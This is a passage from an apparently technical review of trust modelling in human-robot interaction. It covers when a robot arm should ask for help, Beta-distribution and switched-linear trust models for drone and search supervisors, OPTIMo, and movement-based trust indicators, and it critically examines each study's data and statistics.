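| Success, easy object | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Failure, easy object | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Request for help, easy object | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| Success, hard object | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.27 |
| Failure, hard object | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Request for help, hard object | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

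The model counts an intervention as a bad experience, so it has the same effect on trust as a failure.

In this model, successes with easy objects do nothing to restore trust, while a success with a hard object restores it about two-thirds of the time. The team conclude that an easy success has little or no power to repair trust. That may be right, but the model could hardly have produced a different result, because people let the arm take easy objects whatever their trust. The two levels of trust differ only in what people do when the arm reaches for a hard object, so "low trust" comes close to meaning "likely to stop the arm at a hard object". Someone could feel much better about the robot after ten easy successes and still stop it at the next hard object, and the model would show no recovery.

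The low-trust estimates are also imprecise. The standard errors for hard objects run from 0.15 to 0.30 at low trust, against at most 0.07 at high trust, probably because participants were seldom in the low state. The estimate of 0.13 for requests has a standard error of 0.17, so the data are compatible with requests having no effect. They are also compatible with requests and failures restoring trust equally well, since the two estimates differ by only 0.01. Low trust may tend to recover a little by the next hard object whatever the robot does, in which case the recovery would be included in the estimate for whichever event came in between.

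The team checked their hidden state against the trust people reported. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 each time the robot cleared a shelf, and the team did not use these ratings to fit the model. The model's median estimate of the probability of high trust rose with the rating. On a curve fitted to these medians, the probability is about 0.46 at a rating of 3, 0.86 at 6 and 0.88 at 10. The estimates therefore separate doubtful people from fairly trusting ones, but barely distinguish a 6 from a 10. Nobody gave a rating below 3, so the bottom of the scale is untested. The team call the estimates and the ratings isomorphic, which seems too strong because the curve only tracks medians and is nearly flat over half its length.

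### The threshold rule

The team put these estimates into a POMDP and solved it for the best policy. Under that policy, the robot never asks for help with an easy object. It attempts a hard object if its probability that trust is high exceeds about 0.73, and otherwise it asks for help. On the curve just described, 0.73 corresponds to a trust rating of a little over 4 out of 10.

Most of this rule follows from the points for a single object. At high trust, an attempt at a hard object is worth 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.175 points, and at low trust it is worth 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.5375, since an intervention adds nothing. If the robot assigns probability b to high trust, an attempt is worth as much as a request when

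1.175b + 0.5375(1 − b) = 1

which gives b ≈ 0.73. This calculation uses the study's figures but ignores the future completely, and it lands on the threshold that the full planner found. A robot that looked only one object ahead would behave almost identically.

This is a little surprising, because the team describe the robot as building trust when it asks. By their own estimates, an attempt is more likely to restore low trust. A person with low trust lets the arm try a hard object with probability 0.43, the arm then succeeds with probability 0.75, and the success restores trust with probability 0.64, for an overall probability of about 0.21, compared with 0.13 for a request. The robot asks at low trust because asking earns one point for certain, while an attempt earns about half a point on average. The small gain in trust is a bonus. Near the threshold, the two options also leave trust at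 about the same level. Starting from a probability of 0.73, trust averages about 0.74 after an attempt and 0.77 after a request, a difference too small to move the threshold much.

The same arithmetic gives the range of robots for which trust matters at all. If the arm succeeded with fewer than about 72% of hard objects, asking would be the better choice even with a fully trusting supervisor. If it succeeded with more than about 90%, an attempt would be better even at low trust. At 75%, the arm in the study is only just good enough for high trust to be worth exploiting. (These limits assume that people would intervene as often as before, which is unlikely if the arm became much better or worse.)

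The robot's choice also depends on the value of an intervention. If an intervention earned 1 point, the same as a request, attempting a hard object would be worth about 1.11 points even at low trust, and the robot would never have an immediate reason to ask. The break-even value is about 0.81 points. A designer who thinks stepping in takes a supervisor only slightly more effort than answering a request should therefore build a robot that tries everything and lets the person stop it.

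The break-even point is uncertain because it depends on how people behave when trust is low. The estimated probability that they let the arm act is then 0.43, with a standard error of 0.15. Raising this estimate by one standard error lowers the break-even point to about 0.61, and reducing it by one standard error raises the break-even point to about 0.79.

### A worked run

A short run, calculated from the study's figures, shows how the rule behaves. The robot starts with a probability of 0.82 that trust is high. The first hard object comes up, 0.82 is above 0.73, and the robot makes an attempt. It fails. High trust survives a failure with probability 0.67 and low trust recovers with probability 0.12, so the new estimate is

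0.82 × 0.67 + 0.18 × 0.12 ≈ 0.57

The robot therefore asks for help with the next hard object. Each request moves 13% of the remaining probability from low trust to high, so b becomes b + 0.13(1 − b). Four requests raise the estimate from 0.57 to 0.63, 0.68, 0.72 and finally 0.75, after which the robot will attempt a hard object again. If half the objects are hard, this takes about eight trials. Easy successes along the way don't change the estimate.

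The recovery depends entirely on how much a request for help raises trust, which is the least certain figure in the model. If requests had no effect, the estimate would stay at 0.57, or fall if the robot failed with an easy object, and the robot would ask for help with every hard object. It would never attempt one itself, though a success might restore the person's trust. Undertrust would then reinforce itself, as Lee and See warned, except that the robot would withdraw rather than the person.

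The study's formula for updating the robot's trust estimate uses the difficulty of the object, the robot's choice and whether the experience was good or bad. It does not reweight the probability of high trust by what the person did, although the person's decision is the best evidence available. As a result, the updated probability is 0.57 whether the person intervenes or lets the robot try and it fails.

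The two events ought to lead to different estimates. An intervention at a hard object has probability 0.06 at high trust and 0.57 at low trust. Applying Bayes' rule to the starting estimate of 0.82 gives

0.82 × 0.06 / (0.82 × 0.06 + 0.18 × 0.57) ≈ 0.32

and the change in trust that follows a bad experience then lowers this to about 0.30. If the person instead let the arm try and it failed, their patience would count as evidence of high trust, and the estimate would fall only to about 0.62. Starting from 0.30, the robot would need seven requests to get back above the threshold, and from 0.62 it would need three. The printed formula gives four in both cases, so it makes the robot too bold after an intervention and slightly too timid after an honest failure.

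A follow-up, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan and Srivastava, 2024), closes this gap by tracking trust with a particle filter. The filter keeps many guesses about the person's trust and gives more weight to those that fit what the person has just done, so each decision to rely on the robot or to intervene directly changes the estimate.

### The test with people

The team tested the threshold rule on 20 new participants and discarded data from two of them. Each person supervised the robot for two blocks of 40 trials, half of them hard. The robot followed the trust-aware rule in one block and a trust-agnostic rule in the other. Half the participants started with the trust-aware block.

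The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the trust-agnostic one, a significant difference (p = 0.0007). People intervened less often with the trust-aware robot. It also collected more objects by itself, even though it sometimes asked for help and the other robot never did.

Participants filled in a 14-item trust survey before the experiment and after each block. The average score was 44 at the start, 44.9 after the trust-agnostic block and 50.7 after the trust-aware block. The team scored the three unfavourable items as negative numbers, so the highest possible score is about 79. The difference between the two robots has a p-value of 0.034, and the rise from the initial survey to the one after the trust-aware block has a p-value of 0.055. The evidence that the trust-aware robot earned more trust is only suggestive, because the p-values were not corrected for the three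 comparisons.

The weakest part of the test is the comparison robot, which is trust-agnostic and so has to use one policy for all hard objects. In the first experiment, people intervened in 18.5% of the robot's attempts at hard objects, so an attempt was worth 1.02 points on average, while a request for help was worth 1. Because of that 0.02-point difference, the team had the trust-agnostic robot never ask for help. If people had intervened 20% of the time, the two options would have tied, and at a slightly higher rate the robot would have asked for help with every hard object.

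A robot that always asks for help with hard objects needs no model of trust, avoids every failure and intervention with those objects, and should earn almost as many points. It might also have left people with just as much trust. The larger study did not include such a robot, so the 15-point difference could come mostly from asking at all rather than from asking at the right moments.

The first version of the study did include this comparison. Given its rewards (+2 for a success and −3 for a failure) and the robot's 83% success rate with hard objects, the calculation favoured always asking. The trust-aware robot had a median score of 57, compared with 51 for the robot that always asked. This comparison is fairer, but only five people took part. Mangalindan and colleagues also noticed that some participants lost trust easily and kept intervening even with easy objects, which a model fitted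 to everyone's pooled data cannot capture.

The size of the difference in the larger study is also odd. By the study's own figures, a robot that never asks should average about 20 × 2.79 + 20 × 1.02 = 76 points per block. The best possible policy would average about 79, even with a supervisor whose trust stayed high. Under the model, then, asking should gain the robot a few points at most, but the observed medians were 15 points apart, one below the predicted range and the other above it. Chance could explain part of this, because turning two failures into successes adds 14 points to a score, but the significance test makes it unlikely that chance explains all of it. People may also react much more strongly to a robot that never asks than the model predicts, which would be a stronger reason for robots to ask but also evidence against this particular model.

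### Does asking for help restore trust?

The team suggests that asking for help can restore trust because a person with low trust already expects the robot to fail, so a robot that asks seems careful. This is plausible, and it would give robots an unusually honest way to repair trust, since by asking for help with a hard object the robot also shows the person its real limits. But the evidence for this explanation has weakened with more data. The estimated probability that a request at a hard object restores trust fell from 0.44 with nine participants to 0.13 with 33.

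Mangalindan and Srivastava's follow-up looks more favourable at first. They had 11 people supervise the same kind of robot while keeping a cursor inside a moving ball, and collected a trust rating on an 11-point scale after every trial. Their model treats trust as a continuous number T, which changes after each trial according to

T′ = 0.92T + B

plus some random noise. B depends on the event. It is 0.78 for a success with a hard object, 0.76 for a success with an easy one, 0.52 for a request at a hard object and 0.26 for a request at an easy one. Failures have values of −0.43 (hard) and −0.38 (easy), and interventions −0.12. They take the positive values for requests as a sign that asking can repair and increase trust.

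But the factor of 0.92 takes away 8% of trust at every step, and B has to make up for that before trust can rise. For someone at 7, close to the average rating in the experiment, a request at a hard object gives 0.92 × 7 + 0.52 = 6.96, so trust doesn't rise. Someone at 5 would go up to 5.12. Requests pull trust toward 6.5 at hard objects and 3.25 at easy ones, while successes pull it toward 9.5 or more. So asking at a hard object does far less damage than a failure, which would take someone from 7 to about 6.0, but it does little to raise trust unless trust is already low.

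The follow-up also differs from the two-level model on easy objects, since it gives easy and hard successes nearly the same effect. Other experiments suggest that ordinary successes do raise trust. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of an arm putting a water bottle in the trash and had them bet two dollars on either the robot or a coin toss. Some failures made people much less willing to bet on the robot, but people saw it as reliable again after watching it succeed, without any apology or explanation. In a simulated hospital delivery task with 16 people, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, estimated a 0.21 probability that a success restores low trust, higher than for any message the robot gave after a failure.

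These findings may be compatible with the two-level model. Violette and colleagues measured perceived reliability, which is narrower than trust, and their robot succeeded at the same task it had failed. The collecting robot's easy successes were with a different kind of object from the one people worried about. If trust is specific to a task, in Lee and See's sense, a robot restores it by succeeding at the task the person doubts, because a run of easy successes is evidence about a different task.

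Two experiments with physical robots more directly compared asking for help with not asking, and neither found a difference in trust. In *VADER* (Ahn, Gonzalez Arenas and colleagues, 2024), a robot had to clear a table in an office kitchen, but two chairs blocked its route. In one condition it asked a nearby person for help, and in the other it gave up. Nineteen people took part, and 18 completed all the questionnaires. Participants' ratings of whether they could trust the robot to accomplish the task did not differ significantly between conditions, although the robot always finished when it asked for help. It also took more than 15 minutes when it asked, compared with about 5 when it gave up, and the delay may have offset some of the benefit of finishing. The main concern behind the experiment was that asking would make a robot seem less capable, and there was no sign of that either. With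 so few people, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, had 20 people supervise a four-legged robot as it explored an outdoor area, while also checking images of objects the robot had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions. The robot never asked for help in one, asked whenever it got stuck or stopped making progress in another, and followed a learned policy in the third. This policy learns from past missions when the robot is unlikely to make progress alone and when a person's help is likely to make a difference, but it doesn't use trust.

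| | Never asks | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Requests per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The differences in area, requests and workload are significant, but the difference in trust is not (p = 0.331). Participants said that because of the requests, they didn't have to watch the robot constantly, and that the requests were most useful when they were focused on the image task.

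Asking for help has a similar benefit in Mangalindan and Srivastava's follow-up, because the robot stops and waits after asking, so the person can finish tracking the ball before picking up the joystick. When the person is tracking badly, which suggests that they are busy watching the robot, the planner therefore asks for help with every hard object, whatever the level of trust. Trust affects its decision only when tracking is going well. In a test with five people, this policy had a median score of 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that never asked, and people intervened 16 times instead of 23.

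Jiang and colleagues also drop the object-collecting studies' assumption that help always works. In Mangalindan and colleagues' task, the person always collects the object, so a request is worth one point whoever answers it. In Jiang and colleagues' exploration task, people sometimes sent the robot somewhere useless. There, 47% of the fixed rule's requests led to an intervention followed by measurable progress, compared with 63% of the learned policy's. A robot that asks for help because trust is low therefore also needs to take into account whether the person can provide it.

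## Estimating trust in surveillance drones from their successes and failures

Mangalindan and colleagues fitted their model of trust to what supervisors did when an arm reached for an object. Someone steering several drones may do nothing so informative for minutes at a time, and asking them for a rating every few seconds would interrupt the work. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, therefore estimate trust mainly from the robot's own record of successes and failures. They built a trust dynamics model with no trust-behaviour model attached. (The reconnaissance robot, below, plans with the same model.)

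### A hundred trials with four drones

The data came from an experiment by Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*. Participants in a simulated surveillance mission steered four drones with a joystick and looked for threats in the images the drones sent back. Each task had its own display, and participants could open only one at a time. The drones raised an alert when they detected a threat, but detection was only 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, so they sometimes missed a threat or raised a false alarm.

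Each person completed 100 trials in about an hour and rated their trust after every one. Guo and Yang used data from the 39 participants whose drones gave a simple danger or no-danger alert.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang wanted a formula that fits what earlier experiments had found. Trust depends on what it was a moment ago, failures usually change it more than successes do, and it settles down as people get used to a machine. They represent trust after each trial as a Beta distribution, a curve confined to the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Roughly, α is the accumulated weight of good experiences and β the accumulated weight of bad ones. The predicted trust t is the mean of the distribution:

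t = α / (α + β)

A success adds a fixed gain wˢ to α, and a failure adds a different gain wᶠ to β. The starting values α₀ and β₀ represent the person's attitude before the task, so the model uses four numbers for each person.

Guo and Yang illustrate the model with gains of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. Suppose a person starts at (100, 50), where trust is 100/150, or about 0.67. After a success the numbers are (120, 50), and trust rises to 120/170, or about 0.71. After a failure they are (100, 100), and trust falls to 0.50. The failure lowers trust about four times as much as the success would have raised it, and the drones would need five successes in a row to bring it back to 0.67.

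Even with these gains, a success can change trust more than a failure does. For someone at (50, 200), whose trust is only 0.20, a success adds about 0.06 and a failure subtracts about 0.03, because trust that low has little room to fall.

The effect of an event also shrinks with experience. After 100 trials with 90% reliable drones, the person in the example is at (1900, 550), with trust of about 0.78. One more failure now lowers trust by less than 0.02, about a tenth of the drop that a failure on the first trial would have caused. The Beta model thus distinguishes a new user from an experienced one even when both report 0.67, whereas in Chen and colleagues' linear formula an event of a given kind has the same average effect on everyone with the same trust.

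However, the tally doesn't depend on the order of events. Ninety successes followed by ten failures give the same result, (1900, 550), as ten failures followed by ninety successes. Someone who has just watched ten failures in a row probably wouldn't trust the drones as much as someone who has just watched ninety successes. The model also conflicts with Chen and colleagues' primacy effect, in which early events count for more.

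The spread of the distribution around its mean describes how far a person's ratings scatter around the prediction. Dividing all four numbers by ten, to give a start of (10, 5) and gains of 2 and 5, would leave every predicted value unchanged but raise the standard deviation of the first distribution from about 0.04 to 0.12. The ratio between the gains therefore determines how lopsided a person's reactions are, while the overall size of the gains partly reflects how consistently the person uses the rating scale.

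### Where trust settles

If the drones have constant reliability r, then after n trials they have succeeded about rn times and failed about (1 − r)n times. Predicted trust is then

(α₀ + rnwˢ) / (α₀ + β₀ + rnwˢ + (1 − r)nwᶠ)

As n grows, the starting values become negligible next to the terms that contain n. Dropping them and cancelling n gives the long-run level:

rwˢ / (rwˢ + (1 − r)wᶠ)

With equal gains, this is simply r, so trust ends up matching the drones' reliability. With gains of 20 and 50 and 90% reliability, it is

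0.9 × 20 / (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50) = 18/23 ≈ 0.78

If a person gives failures more weight, their trust therefore ends up below the drones' real reliability, however long they work with the drones and whatever their initial attitude. It settles near 0.62 for drones that are 80% reliable and near 0.48 for drones that are 70% reliable. In Lee and See's terms, this person's trust has good resolution, because it differs more between the three kinds of drone than their reliability does, but it is poorly calibrated.

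Calling this undertrust assumes that a trust rating of 0.78 means a reliability of 78%. People moving a slider may not intend that, and in the experiment they rated perceived reliability separately. Giving failures extra weight may also be sensible. If a missed threat does far more harm than a correct detection does good, people have a reason to rate their trust in the drones below 0.9.

When Guo and Yang fitted the model to the participants, wᶠ was generally larger than wˢ. Most participants also started with a favourable view of the drones, with α₀ larger than β₀ on average. But the values 20 and 50 are only illustrative, so 0.78 is an example of where trust can settle, not a measurement.

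### Fitting the model to one person

Guo and Yang estimate a new user's four numbers from earlier users' data and from a short training period in which the new user rates their trust after every trial. They use maximum a posteriori estimation to find the four numbers that best explain the new user's ratings, while giving more weight to values that were common among earlier users.

They tested this on each of the 39 participants, treating the other 38 as earlier users. Participants rated their trust after each of the first ten trials and then after every tenth trial. The predictions had an average root-mean-square error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large misses count for more. The standard deviation across participants was 0.053, so the model worked much better for some people than for others.

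The error of 0.072 therefore depends on asking people about their trust as well as on the record. By the end of the session, the model has used about 18 ratings from the person whose trust it predicts. The error falls to 0.059 with a rating every second trial and rises to 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Extending the training period from 10 trials to 40 helps less, reducing the error only from 0.072 to 0.068.

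Guo and Yang compared their model with two older ones. Lee and Moray's time-series model from the pasteurisation plant had an error of 0.101, and Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo had an error of 0.139. Both differences from Guo and Yang's model are statistically significant. OPTIMo normally uses the person's behaviour too, but Guo and Yang removed that part so that all three models would work from the performance record.

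The evaluation lacks a simpler baseline in which the robot assumes that the person's last trust rating holds until the next one. Most participants' trust varied at first and then levelled off, so this baseline might be nearly as accurate as the Beta model. Without it, we can't tell how much of the Beta model's accuracy comes from the record of successes and failures.

### Bayesian decision makers, oscillators and disbelievers

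Guo and Yang then sorted the participants with k-means clustering, a method that groups people whose measurements lie close together. The two measurements were the model's error for each person and the average logarithm of their reported trust. Three groups emerged:

- **Bayesian decision makers** changed their trust much as the model predicts. They reacted to successes and failures, and their trust settled with experience.
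- **Oscillators** had trust that swung widely throughout, so the model predicted it poorly.
- **Disbelievers** kept their trust very low whatever the drones did. Four participants almost always gave ratings of this kind.

The first group's name slightly overstates how closely its members follow Bayes' rule, since someone using the rule to estimate a drone's reliability would give a success and a failure equal weight. The oscillators are defined partly by the model's large errors in predicting their trust. Some may have reacted strongly to each alert, while others may have responded to something the model leaves out, and either could produce a large error.

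In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) found the same three types in a different task. Forty-five people guided a simulated soldier through 100 houses, any of which might contain a threat. Before each house, a drone recommended either sending in an armoured vehicle, which took about ten seconds, or entering directly, which took five points off the soldier's health if there was a threat. The participant made the final decision and then rated their trust in the drone's recommendations.

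This task has no obvious definition of success, because the drone must weigh time against health. Bhat and colleagues count a recommendation as a success if following it would have earned a higher immediate reward than doing the opposite. This definition lets them keep the Beta model, but a sensible recommendation can count as a failure through bad luck, such as when the drone advises direct entry because a threat is very unlikely and one turns out to be present.

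Bhat and colleagues used 20 houses for training and then updated each person's numbers after every five houses, but the prediction error was still 0.127, well above Guo and Yang's 0.072. The tasks and participants differ too much to say why, but the higher error suggests that the model will not always be as accurate as it was in Guo and Yang's study.

Bhat and colleagues also looked for traits that distinguish the three types. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the other two groups and were less extroverted than the oscillators. They also tended to be less agreeable, though those comparisons fell just short of significance. The questionnaires covered eight traits, and with a correction for eight tests, the difference in expectations (p = 0.006) would be borderline and the difference in extroversion (p = 0.011) would no longer be significant. Oscillators reported more frustration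 than Bayesian decision makers, but only after the task, so it may have resulted from how the session went.

If traits predict a person's type, a robot could choose a suitable model before the first trial. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) describes a decision tree that predicts type from seven characteristics. It identified 88% of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators. Those percentages measure recall, so they don't count people the tree wrongly places in a group. A robot that mistakes an ordinary user for a disbeliever could start with the wrong model.

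### Adding what the person does

OPTIMo estimates a person's trust from both the robot's performance record and the person's behaviour. Xu (2016), in *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, gives the full model and tests it on 21 roboticists, mostly graduate students. They supervised a simulated drone as it followed boundaries such as a highway, a forest path and a coastline, and could take over the steering with a gamepad at any moment. They also pressed buttons to report whether their trust had risen, fallen or stayed the same, and gave a full trust rating after each session of about a minute.

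In each three-second window, the model first predicts how trust should change given the robot's performance. For one participant, good performance raised predicted trust by 0.0064 per window. The first window of failure lowered it by 0.0118, and each further one by 0.0089. A minute of good tracking would therefore add about 0.13, and a minute of failure would subtract about 0.18.

The model then corrects its prediction of the person's trust using what the person did. The probability that someone takes over depends on their general tendency to step in, their current trust, any recent change in it, and whether they had some other reason to take the controls, such as steering the drone towards a new boundary. The model uses Bayes' rule to shift its estimate towards levels of trust that make the person's action likely.

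For the same participant, the fitted formula gives a 99.6% chance of an intervention when trust is steady at 0.8 and there is no other reason to step in. At 0.9, the chance is close to zero. It drops sharply at about 0.84, so an intervention is very strong evidence that this person's trust is below that level or has just dropped. A boundary this sharp is probably too precise, since it was fitted to only a few minutes of data.

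If the participant takes over because the drone has to follow a new boundary, the formula predicts an intervention even at full trust, so the intervention is almost no evidence about trust. This partly solves the problem of the person who always handles the family crystal personally. It works only if the robot can recognise the other reason for taking over, which it could in Xu's experiment because the software recorded every boundary change.

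Participants' behaviour was a better guide to their trust than the drone's record. The share of time that participants spent in control was strongly related to their trust ratings (F(1,207) = 76.2), while the drone's failure rate was only weakly related to them (F(1,207) = 3.02, p = 0.08). The comparison is somewhat unfair to performance records, because the drone counted a failure only when it couldn't find any boundary. It therefore recorded no failure when it followed the wrong road, although participants could see the mistake and take over.

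Xu trained the model on each person's first five sessions and tested it on the next five. The error was 0.16 with three-second windows and 0.12 with windows covering a whole session. Lee and Moray's model had an error of 0.32 when fitted to each person using only the robot's failures. A version fitted to everyone together and given an outside measure of performance had an error of 0.14. OPTIMo's predictions were significantly correlated with the ratings for only a third of the participants, but with five test ratings per person, only a very strong correlation would be significant.

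OPTIMo estimates trust more accurately than the personal version of Lee and Moray's model in Xu's data, but less accurately in Guo and Yang's, where OPTIMo had no behavioural data to use. The results are compatible if most of OPTIMo's advantage comes from using data on interventions. Neither experiment compares the full OPTIMo with the Beta model.

Xu also used the estimate to change how a robot behaves. When estimated trust falls noticeably below its highest level in the last 15 seconds, the robot slows down and smooths its steering. The slower movement gives the person more time to react, and Xu intended it to look hesitant so that the person would feel invited to help.

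A designer can also keep the Beta distribution but update it from behaviour alone. *CRiDiT* (2026), a testbed for trust calibration, adds to α each time the person accepts the system's output and to β each time they reject it, starting from values based on a questionnaire. This estimate follows reliance closely, but it rises even when someone accepts bad output just because they are busy. The questionnaire does not reverse-score its items on privacy concerns and risk aversion, so a more worried person starts with a higher trust estimate.

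### Different rules for good and bad spells

The Beta model gives successes and failures different weights, but each trial is either one or the other. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a continuous measure of performance. In the experiment, 51 people supervised a simulated group of robots searching a large area for 30 survivors. The supervisor chose how widely the robots spread out. A wider spread made the search faster but less likely to confirm a survivor. Performance was the recent rate of finding survivors compared with a longer-run rate, so it could be positive or negative.

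Their model is linear, with trust at the next step given by

T′ = AT + BP + G

where T is current trust and P is performance. A determines how much of the current trust carries over, B how strongly performance affects it, and G is a constant. The model is a switched-linear one because it uses one set of these numbers when performance is at or above the longer-run rate and another when it is below. Each of these two cases has two further versions that take over when trust is almost at 0% or 100% and keep it within the scale, so the model has six modes in all.

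Williams and colleagues fitted the model to each person and grouped people by their values of A in good and bad spells. They describe 59.2% as ambivalent, 32.6% as pessimistic (quick to lose trust and slow to gain it) and 8.2% as optimistic (the reverse). These percentages correspond to 29, 16 and only 4 people, a total of 49 rather than 51.

The labels don't account for B, the part of the model that measures the response to performance. For the ambivalent group, B is 24.2 in bad spells and 8.9 in good ones, so poor performance affects their trust almost three times as strongly, even though their values of A suggest a balanced response. For the pessimistic group, B is negative in both, so the model predicts that within a good or a bad spell, these people trust the robots less when performance improves. It seems more likely that the performance measure misses what they were reacting to.

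The three groups only partly match Guo and Yang's. A disbeliever has low trust throughout, while a pessimist may have high trust that falls easily. Both studies suggest that one set of numbers won't fit everyone. Williams and colleagues found that the largest errors on new data were smaller with the group models than with a single model for the whole population. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, the largest errors were even smaller than with individual models, which Williams and colleagues attribute to those models fitting one session too closely. A robot that can tell which group a new user belongs to may need fewer ratings from that user, but Williams and colleagues have not yet tested how easily a robot could do this.

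### Updating trust before the task is over

Guo and Yang's model updates its trust estimate only when a trial ends. This may be too late when a robot arm is carrying a heavy tile past an obstacle, since a person can lose trust the moment the arm swings too close. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) updates the Beta distribution at each of the 20 steps in such a task.

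This requires a measure of success at every step. The person first demonstrates the task by moving the arm by hand, so they never have to define good performance in words or numbers. A neural network then learns a reward function that gives movements like the demonstrations high scores. A step with a reward above a threshold adds to α in proportion to the reward, and any other step adds to β.

They also add a discount factor to make older experience count for less. In a simple version, both numbers shrink to 90% of their value before each update, and the gains are again 20 and 50. After ninety successes and then ten failures, trust falls to about 0.18, whereas the model without discounting still gives 0.78. If the failures come first, trust ends close to 1. Discounting makes the order of events matter, but trust no longer settles, because recent events always strongly affect it.

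Dagdanov and colleagues compared their model with Guo and Yang's in five test runs, all with the same participant. The errors are in percentage points:

| Run | Participant's rating | One update per task | Update at every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moderate distrust | 5.6 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Moderate distrust | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | High distrust | 19.2 | 8.9 |
| 4 | High distrust | 18.6 | 3.5 |
| 5 | High distrust | 18.2 | 0.2 |

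The new model was slightly worse in the first two runs and much better in the last three, after the participant's trust had dropped. It differs from the older model in its learned reward, finer steps and discounting, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these helped. The evidence is also very limited, since it comes from one participant who gave only two different ratings.

The ratings came only at the end of each run, so there is no way to check the estimates made during the run, which the method exists to provide. In the first run, estimated trust fell from 16% to below 10% halfway through, then finished at 21%. The participant's trust may have followed that path, or it may have stayed level until the tile arrived.

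### Causes of trust outside the record

Trust can change for reasons unrelated to performance, and a model can't infer those changes from a performance record. Two people who have watched the same drones succeed and fail may trust them differently because one has received an apology or heard a colleague complain. In Mangalindan and colleagues' model of hospital deliveries, trust after a failure depends on both the failure and which of four responses the robot gives. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams with several people and several robots, includes indirect as well as direct experience, and it predicted people's trust significantly better than a model with direct experience alone. A success can also lower trust if it frightens people. The Beta model would have predicted rising trust for the drivers whose trust fell as their car dealt with an obstacle and a pedestrian.

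Guo and Yang's model uses new ratings to correct its predictions, but it can fit an unexpected rating only by adjusting one of its four numbers. If someone's trust drops because of a rumour, the model may overestimate how strongly that person reacts to failures, and then predict too large a drop at the next failure. Signals from the person could help distinguish the effect of a rumour from a strong reaction to failure. *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, part of the workbench case below, uses body movement for this purpose, while Guo and Yang avoid physiological sensors because they can be intrusive and noisy.

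The models also learn to predict the trust people report, which may differ from the trust that guides their behaviour. Someone who has to move a slider 100 times in an hour might leave it alone unless something dramatic happens. Trust would then appear to stabilise partly because the person had tired of answering. Even a drone that could predict the next rating perfectly would need a trust-behaviour model, like the one in the table-clearing task, to predict whether the operator will check its images.

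### Failures that nobody sees

Guo and Yang assume that the outcome of each task is clear-cut and available immediately, but they give an example in which this assumption fails. A home robot reminds an elderly person of a medical appointment that the doctor has already moved, and the person learns of the mistake only on arriving at the surgery. Until then, the person has no reason to trust the robot less, so a model that recorded the failure when it happened would underestimate the person's trust.

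The robot also needs to know the outcome. In the experiment, the researchers knew where every threat was and could mark each detection as right or wrong. A real surveillance drone has no record of the threats it misses. If the operator spots a missed threat, their trust falls while the drone's estimate of that trust rises. If nobody spots it, the estimate may closely match the operator's trust, but both will be too high.

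## Estimating trust at a shared workbench from movement, bodily signals and questionnaires

A robot that works within arm's reach of someone can estimate their trust from more than its own successes and failures. It can measure how quickly the person moves, where they are facing and, with the right sensors, their heart rate. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) used movement to predict which of two robot behaviours a person would trust more.

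### Choosing between two ways of pouring

In the experiment, a robot arm helped people mix chemicals. On a cue, the participant carried a beaker to the pouring position and held it steady while the arm brought a second beaker and poured its contents into the first. Participants believed the chemicals were hazardous, but the beakers held coarse salt.

Three parameters controlled the arm's movement: how long it took to reach the pouring position (5 to 10 seconds), how far it stayed from the person's body (52 to 65 cm), and how high it poured from (26 to 40 cm). After the first two cycles, the participant chose the combination that made them trust the robot more. An optimisation algorithm then proposed a new combination for each cycle, and the participant compared it with their favourite so far. The 14 participants, all students or research staff, completed 16 cycles each, which gave 15 comparisons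 per person and 210 in total.

Each comparison supplies one training label, 1 if the person prefers the new setting and −1 if they prefer the old one. Campagna and colleagues chose this method because absolute trust values are hard to obtain in realistic settings. But someone who would rate their trust in two settings at 2 and 3 out of 7 gives the same label as someone who would rate it at 6 and 7. The model therefore predicts which setting a person would rather trust, not how much they trust the robot. That is enough for tuning an arm's speed and distance, but the table-clearing arm needs an estimate of whether the person trusts it enough to let it take the glass.

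### From movement to indicators

A motion-tracking system recorded each participant's head and body, and a button registered the moment they lifted the beaker. Campagna and colleagues turned these recordings, along with the arm's own motion, into indicators that mostly run from 0 to 1. Reaction time is

|t_H − t_R| / τ

where t_H is when the person starts moving, t_R is when the robot starts, and τ is the duration of the robot's movement. Speed match is

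1 − |hand speed − robot speed|

with each speed first rescaled to its own observed range. If the hand moves at 60% of its range and the arm at 40%, the match is 0.8. Smoothness depends on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The formula adds up the squared jerk over the whole movement to get J, then compares it with the smallest and largest feasible totals:

1 − (J − J_min) / (J_max − J_min)

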